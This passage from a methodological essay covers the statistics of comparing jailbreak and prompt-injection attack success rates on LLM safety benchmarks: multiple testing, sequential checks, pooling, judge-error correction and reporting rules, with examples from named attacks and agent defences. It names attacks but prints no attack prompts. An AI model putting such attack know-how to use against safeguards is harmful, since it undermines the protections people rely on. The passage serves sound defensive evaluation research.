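The count for MMLU-Pro is unchanged if the family is nine tests, one for each pair of neighbouring models. But the scores determine which models are neighbours, so the nine pairs were not really fixed in advance. If the family is all 45 pairs, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 2.14. Distinguishing the fifth and sixth models would then take about 12,400 questions, slightly more than the benchmark has, and the count would be five.

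Clustering had the largest effect. The fourth and fifth models are 6.6 points apart, and without clustering, 433 questions would be enough to resolve the gap. But the gap is concentrated in certain subjects, so treating the 14 subjects as clusters raises the number needed to 13,621. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, five or six pairs of models were unresolved in 99.9% of cases. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left nine. Clustering by subject makes sense for a claim about new subjects. For a claim about only these 14, the fourth and fifth models clearly differ.

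Both leaderboards measure capability, mainly knowledge and reasoning, so these shares do not apply to safety scores. Their benchmarks have about 1,200 to 12,000 questions. Most safety benchmarks have far fewer, so a small gap between two defences is likely to be harder to detect.

### Reporting the best of many variants

Suppose a team tries ten variants of a defence on the same 200 prompts and reports the one with the lowest attack success rate. If all ten have a true rate of 20%, the lowest measured rate averages about 15.6% if the results are independent, and about 17% if their correlation is 0.5. The confidence interval for the selected variant does not account for this selection, so it is centred too low. Picking the best of ten training seeds has the same effect.

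The simplest remedy is to choose the variant on one set of prompts and measure it on another. The final comparison is then a single test at the 0.05 level and needs no correction, however many variants the team tried. For a claim about a training method, the team should report the mean and spread over all seeds instead of the result from the best seed. It should also try the same number of variants for the baseline, or the comparison will favour the method with more tries.

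If there are no fresh prompts, the team can compare every variant with the baseline, including those it discarded, and apply Holm's procedure to all the comparisons. Arawjo's evalstats package widens the intervals for all pairwise differences together and puts statistically tied conditions into bands, which helps show when a winner is not clearly ahead. Arawjo warns that Bonferroni's correction is too cautious for comparisons that share items, because their results are strongly dependent.

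Ackerman and colleagues note that testing only the best system against the second-best needs no correction for multiple comparisons, even though researchers choose the pair after seeing the scores. When many systems are equally good, the top two tend to score closer together than a random pair, so choosing them does not inflate the gap. It still makes the winner's score overstate its performance.

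### Testing after every batch of prompts

A team might compare its defences after 100 prompts, add another 100 if the difference is not significant, and test again. If the defences are equally effective and the team tests up to five batches this way, the chance of a significant result at some point is about 14%, not 5%. With ten batches, it is about 19%.

The team can avoid this by fixing the number of prompts in advance and testing once. If it wants to be able to stop early, it can fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 0.05 significance threshold between them, for example by running five tests at 0.01 each.

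When nobody knows how many looks there will be, an *anytime-valid* test keeps the error rate at 5% however often the team checks. Kotawala describes one for pass-or-fail data. If b and c are the two counts of discordant prompts, it computes

θᵇ(1 − θ)ᶜ / (½)ᵇ⁺ᶜ

for 98 values of θ from 0.01 to 0.99, leaving out 0.5, and averages them. Each value measures how much better a coin with bias θ predicts the split than a fair coin does. If the defences are equal, the chance that the average ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the team can stop as soon as it does. For the fictional team's overlapping case, with a split of 18 to 4, the average is about 25, and the result would be significant even with constant checking.

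In simulations based on two real pairs of models, this test needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions as the fixed-size formula. Under this test, the fifth and sixth models on MMLU-Pro become unresolved. Kotawala writes that their data fail to cross the stricter threshold, but by his formula their split of 1,680 to 1,454 gives about 79, well above the threshold of 20. The difference between the two models is therefore significant under continuous monitoring and lacks only the additional margin needed for 80% power.

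This kind of test remains valid for a single comparison as its data grow. Adding models to a leaderboard also adds comparisons, which still need a correction for how many there are.

### Pooling benchmarks with different criteria

Suppose a team combines 400 prompts from one benchmark, where any response other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, with 100 from another, where only a detailed harmful answer counts. A new defence lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points on the first benchmark and raises it by 6 on the second. The pooled rate falls by 2.8 points, so the defence appears to help, even though it lets through detailed harmful answers more often on the second benchmark. The pooled rate doesn't estimate a clearly defined quantity, and it depends on how many prompts happen to come from each benchmark.

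If the team saved the responses, it can judge them all again by one criterion and then pool them. Otherwise it should report each benchmark separately and apply Holm's procedure across them. Demšar accepts averages over datasets only for related problems, such as records of one disease from different hospitals.

Ackerman and colleagues combine the test results instead of the scores. Their software tests each benchmark separately and takes a harmonic mean of the p-values, adjusted for the number of tests. A small combined p-value is evidence of a difference on at least one benchmark, not on all of them. With two-sided tests, it can also be small when different defences do better on different benchmarks, so the team also needs the direction and size of each gap to interpret it.

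## Reporting a comparison and checking one published without intervals

Several machine-learning conferences ask authors for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, but many papers still publish success rates without any of these. A full report of one comparison needs only a table row and a few sentences. If a paper gives only the rates and the number of prompts, a reader can often still work out whether the difference could have been significant.

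### What conferences and public institutes ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects any paper without one before review. One question on the checklist is whether the paper reports properly defined error bars or "other appropriate information about the statistical significance" of its experiments. Authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the results that support their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

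Whether a ± figure is a standard deviation or a standard error can change a conclusion. Suppose a paper reports a success rate of 20 ± 3% from five training seeds. If 3 points is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the mean. If 3 points is the standard error, the interval extends 8.3 points on either side.

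NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that reach impossible values, such as the negative rates that the Wald interval can include.

Authors may answer no if they have a good reason. NeurIPS (2022) gave the amount of computation required as an example, and the current checklist keeps it. That reason can excuse a missing set of training seeds or attack searches, but not a missing interval over prompts, because the team already has the verdicts and can calculate the interval in less than a second.

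NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers for its Evaluations and Datasets track that they may use the checklist and that a "no" answer is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers of papers on evaluation methods should assess statistical soundness. The conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies, so a reader can check whether reviewers asked for intervals or more seeds and how the authors responded.

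Other venues have similar rules. Reviewers for the conference AISTATS can rate a contribution as only "somewhat significant" when its empirical gains lack baselines or statistical rigour. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, how settings were chosen, and summary statistics such as variance or error bars. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, has its own checklist and asks reviewers to treat it as one factor among several.

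A paper can satisfy the NeurIPS checklist item without testing the difference it claims. Reporting error bars on each success rate is enough to answer yes, even though overlapping bars do not show whether two methods differ. The item also sets no significance level and does not require a paired analysis.

According to Arawjo, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST have proposed guidelines in which they ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and mitigate the errors of language model judges. He objects that the guidelines recommend no particular methods for small samples or judge scores, where familiar methods such as the bootstrap often fail.

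### What papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Only 16.0% of them, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. The papers came from the proceedings of six conferences, starting in 2018 or 2020 depending on the conference and ending in 2024. A keyword search and a screening by GPT-4o mini narrowed 46,114 articles to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 by hand and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

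The 16.0% figure is approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to the same answer on 76% of papers. The 16.0% also includes papers that used an unsuitable method, so the share with a correct analysis is probably lower.

It also isn't specific to safety research. Alignment accounted for 8.1% of the benchmarks, and the review covered papers that introduce benchmarks, not papers that compare attacks or defences on existing ones. The latest papers in the review date from 2024, before most of the tools and guidance for evaluations appeared, so practice may have improved since.

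The executive summary of the recent *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports a comparison without intervals. The benchmark applies known attacks to 264 harmful prompts on eight open-weight systems and reports results for eleven attacks. The summary gives the average share of unsafe responses as 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 points.

The overall average increase of 7.57 points is reported more precisely than eight systems can justify. The three smaller systems had an average increase of about 21 points. If every system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points, so the overall average is not typical of either group. Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Even if the other five all gave more, a sign test on the eight systems would have a p-value of 0.73. The benchmark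 is therefore much better evidence about these eight systems than about open-weight systems in general. MLCommons calls the difference between smaller and larger systems preliminary and plans to reduce the margins of error in version 1.1.

MLCommons withholds the attack prompts because attackers could reuse them. Outsiders could still do a paired analysis if MLCommons published how many prompts failed in both conditions, in only one, or in neither, and these counts would not reveal any prompts.

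### A model report

Suppose the fictional team has the overlapping results from earlier, where 18 prompts succeeded only against defence A and 4 only against defence B. People also labelled both responses to 100 of the 200 prompts, chosen at random. The team could publish this row:

| Prompts | Runs | ASR, A | ASR, B | Only A / only B | Difference (95% interval) | McNemar, mid-p | Difference corrected for judge errors |
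|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 20.0% | 13.0% | 18 / 4 | 7.0 points (2.3 to 11.6) | p = 0.003 | 6.0 points (0.8 to 11.2) |

The text would then give the details that do not fit in the row:

> With one response per prompt and one run per defence, the attack succeeded on 40 of 200 prompts against defence A (20.0%) and on 26 against defence B (13.0%). The paired difference is 7.0 percentage points (95% Bonett–Price interval 2.3 to 11.6; two-sided mid-p McNemar test, p = 0.003). This was the only planned comparison, so the p-value is not corrected for multiple tests. People labelled the responses to 100 random prompts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 1 of 19 successes against A and 1 of 13 against B, and wrongly flagged 2 of 81 failed attacks against A and 1 of 87 against B as successes. Corrected for these errors, the difference is 6.0 points (95% interval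 0.8 to 11.2).

The correction applies the weighted form of prediction-powered inference to the difference between A and B on each prompt. On the 100 labelled prompts, the judge's verdicts showed 7 more successes against A than against B, and the human labels showed 6 more. The judge made five errors in 200 verdicts, each on a different prompt, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Even so, the correction raises the p-value for the difference from 0.003 to about 0.02.

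The smaller p-value is for the difference in how often the judge would flag responses to new prompts, and the larger one is for the difference in how often people would call the responses harmful. A claim about safety should be based on the second, so the team should name the corrected difference as its main result before it sees the data.

A paper with several comparisons should give the number of tests and both the raw and the corrected p-values, because correction can change which differences are significant. In Chandrahas's comparison of nine language models, three gaps between neighbours in the ranking each have a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.065. A two-proportion test on the published accuracies gives raw p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for all three, so each would have been significant if tested alone. The corrected values match because Holm's procedure never gives a larger raw p-value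 a smaller corrected one.

The other five gaps, from 1.5 to 6.2 points, all have a corrected p-value of 0.0036. This is 36 tests times 0.0001, the smallest p-value that a permutation test with 9,999 shuffles can give. It therefore reflects the number of shuffles more than the strength of the evidence, and a paper should report such a value as an upper limit.

Software can produce much of the report. Chandrahas's evalci reads the output of two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and prints a sentence with the difference, its interval, the test, the p-value and the number of items. The user has to add both rates, the number of runs and the judge's errors. Arawjo's evalstats takes a spreadsheet with one row for each item and condition, and can correct for judge errors if the spreadsheet includes human labels. It draws each estimate as a gradient that fades with distance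 from it, because earlier research found that readers judge uncertainty better from these plots than from bar charts with error bars.

### A defence paper that claims no significance

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence for AI agents that use tools and compares it with other defences on eight benchmarks and three target models. Its main tables contain only point estimates. The appendix names an exact McNemar test with Holm's correction as the method for any formal comparison, and states that the paper claims no statistical significance from the rates in the tables.

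They give several other details that the model report above would need in a larger study. For each rate, they record the number of successes, valid cases, invalid cases and technical failures. They move a result out of the main table if more than 5% of its cases failed for technical reasons. They do not pool success rates across benchmarks, because the benchmarks define success differently. They acknowledge that their study of the defence's components is a single run with one seed and cannot show whether the results are stable. However, they do not report how often their judge agrees with people.

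One result does have an interval. Li and colleagues ran an adaptive search, in which the attacker learns from failed attempts, on 30 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. The search succeeded on 21 pairs without the defence and on none with it, and the 95% Wilson interval for the defended rate runs from 0 to 11.4%. These counts are enough to test the difference. Since no attack succeeded against the defended agent, all 21 discordant pairs favour the defence, and the exact p-value is about 0.000001. This is strong evidence that the defence works against this search, but the true success rate with the defence could still be about one in ten.

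If a paper names a test but doesn't run it, readers have only the point estimates. Li and colleagues summarise theirs by counting the results in which their defence has the lowest attack success rate. It is alone in first place in 62 of 79 results and tied for first in 14. In this count, a lead of one prompt is worth the same as a lead of 50. The count is useful evidence that the defence performs well across many settings, but it can't show which of the 62 leads would hold on new prompts. The individual outcomes were already saved, so running the named test would have taken almost no extra work.

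### Checking a paper that gives only rates

To check a difference between two success rates, a reader can first multiply each rate by the number of prompts. On 50 prompts, a rate of 0.46 means 23 successes. If the result isn't close to a whole number, the paper probably left out some prompts or averaged over several runs, and the following check doesn't apply.

Let d be the gap between the two counts. For two methods with one pass-or-fail result on each of the same prompts, d is also the difference between the two kinds of discordant prompt. The number of discordant prompts is therefore at least d. The exact McNemar test gives its smallest p-value when there are exactly d of them and all favour the same method. This is as likely as d tosses of a fair coin all landing on the same side:

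smallest p = 2 × 0.5^d.

The smallest possible p-value on this test is 0.0625 for a gap of five prompts and 0.031 for a gap of six, so a gap of fewer than six prompts can never be significant at the 0.05 level. If the paper makes 50 comparisons, the strictest limit under Bonferroni's or Holm's correction is 0.001, and a gap must be at least 11 prompts to meet it.

| Shared prompts | Smallest gap that can be significant, one test | Smallest gap that can meet the strictest limit for 50 tests |
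|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 11 points |
| 159 | 3.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| 520 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |

The smallest gap that can be statistically significant depends on the test. It is five prompts for the mid-p version and four for the uncorrected chi-square version, which is unreliable for such small counts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on the same 50 requests. On the target model Qwen3-8B, their Qwen3 judge gives the DeepInception attack a success rate of 0.50, the highest in this column, and the AutoDAN attack 0.46. These rates correspond to 25 and 23 successes. Because the gap is only two requests, the exact p-value is at least 0.5 however the successes are distributed, and it would be 0.89 if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request. The difference therefore cannot be significant, and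 Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it is.

A gap that passes the check may still not be significant. On Vicuna-7B, the same judge gives AutoDAN a success rate of 0.64 and the in-context attack 0.44, or 32 successes to 22. The smallest possible p-value is 0.002, which occurs if AutoDAN succeeds on every request where the in-context attack does. If the two attacks overlap as little as possible, 28 requests succeed only with AutoDAN and 18 only with the in-context attack, and the p-value is about 0.18. The published rates are compatible with either value.

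The uncertainty disappears when one method succeeds on every prompt or on none, because all discordant prompts then favour the same method. On Vicuna, the attack PAP succeeded on all 50 requests and AutoDAN on 32. All 18 discordant requests therefore favour PAP, which gives an exact p-value of 0.000008. However, PAP was scored on the best of five responses to each request and AutoDAN on a single final response, so the test does not show that PAP is stronger under equal conditions.

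Some tables also omit the number of prompts, as does the main results table in *PACE*, which gives only percentages. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, the worst attack success rates without the defence are 19.05%, 9.52% and 4.76% for the three target models, and the highest rate with the defence is 7.14%. The smallest number of cases that could produce all four rates is 42, with 8, 4, 2 and 3 successes. Larger multiples of 42 would also fit, but the scores for useful work on the same benchmark fit a total of 84 tasks.

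The target model with a rate of 4.76% had no successful attacks once it was defended. Its original rate was so low that even a drop to zero, which is two cases in 42 or at most four in 84, could not have been significant under the exact test.

On very large benchmarks, a rounded accuracy does not give the exact number of correct answers. A percentage reported to one decimal place on the 14,042 questions of MMLU fixes that number only to within about seven. This rarely matters when the gap is wide, but when the result is close to the cut-off, a reader should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest counts that match the reported accuracies.

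### The case against significance thresholds

Many statisticians prefer an estimate with its interval to a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". One reason is that a slight change in the evidence can change the verdict, as it did for the two language models compared on HellaSwag. The verdict also leaves out the size of the difference, which may be too small to matter.

Selecting results by significance also exaggerates them. Suppose many teams test defences that lower the success rate by 3 points, on benchmarks where the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points. A result is significant only if the observed gap exceeds about 4.5 points, which happens about a quarter of the time. If conferences published only these significant improvements, readers would see an average gap of 5.9 points, almost twice the true one.

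Arawjo designed evalstats around estimates and intervals rather than p-values. He still included p-values because many venues and researchers may expect them, but users can turn them off.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to what he calls statistics creep in the reporting rules at NeurIPS, which added "other information about the statistical significance" to its question in 2023 and detailed instructions on error bars in 2024. He accepts that authors should check whether a result is stable, since so much of machine learning relies on randomised algorithms.

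The instruction to state what the error bars capture is worth keeping for safety benchmarks, because error bars over prompts, responses and training seeds support different conclusions, and a reader cannot tell from a chart which kind it shows. Recht is right, though, that more rules do not guarantee better evidence. A team can follow all of them and still compare rates that measure different things.

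The main argument for a threshold is that people have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a paper or replace an old defence with a new one. Without a rule fixed in advance, a team whose new defence leads by 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7, can call its own result promising and a competitor's identical result inconclusive. Corrections for multiple tests also need a threshold, because they control how often false findings cross it. Readers who see only an interval often just check whether it includes zero, which amounts to the same test.

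This argument is much stronger for developers than for conferences. NeurIPS asks for information about uncertainty without requiring a significant result, so its reviewers can accept a careful study that finds no difference. A developer does need a rule, but it need not be p < 0.05 in every case. Replacing a defence that works calls for stronger evidence than choosing between two new ones that cost the same. The developer can also base the rule on intervals, for example by switching only if the whole interval for the fall in attack success lies above 2 points and the upper limit for extra refusals lies below 5. If a paper reports the difference, its interval and the exact p-value, readers can apply their own rules instead of relying on the threshold behind an asterisk.
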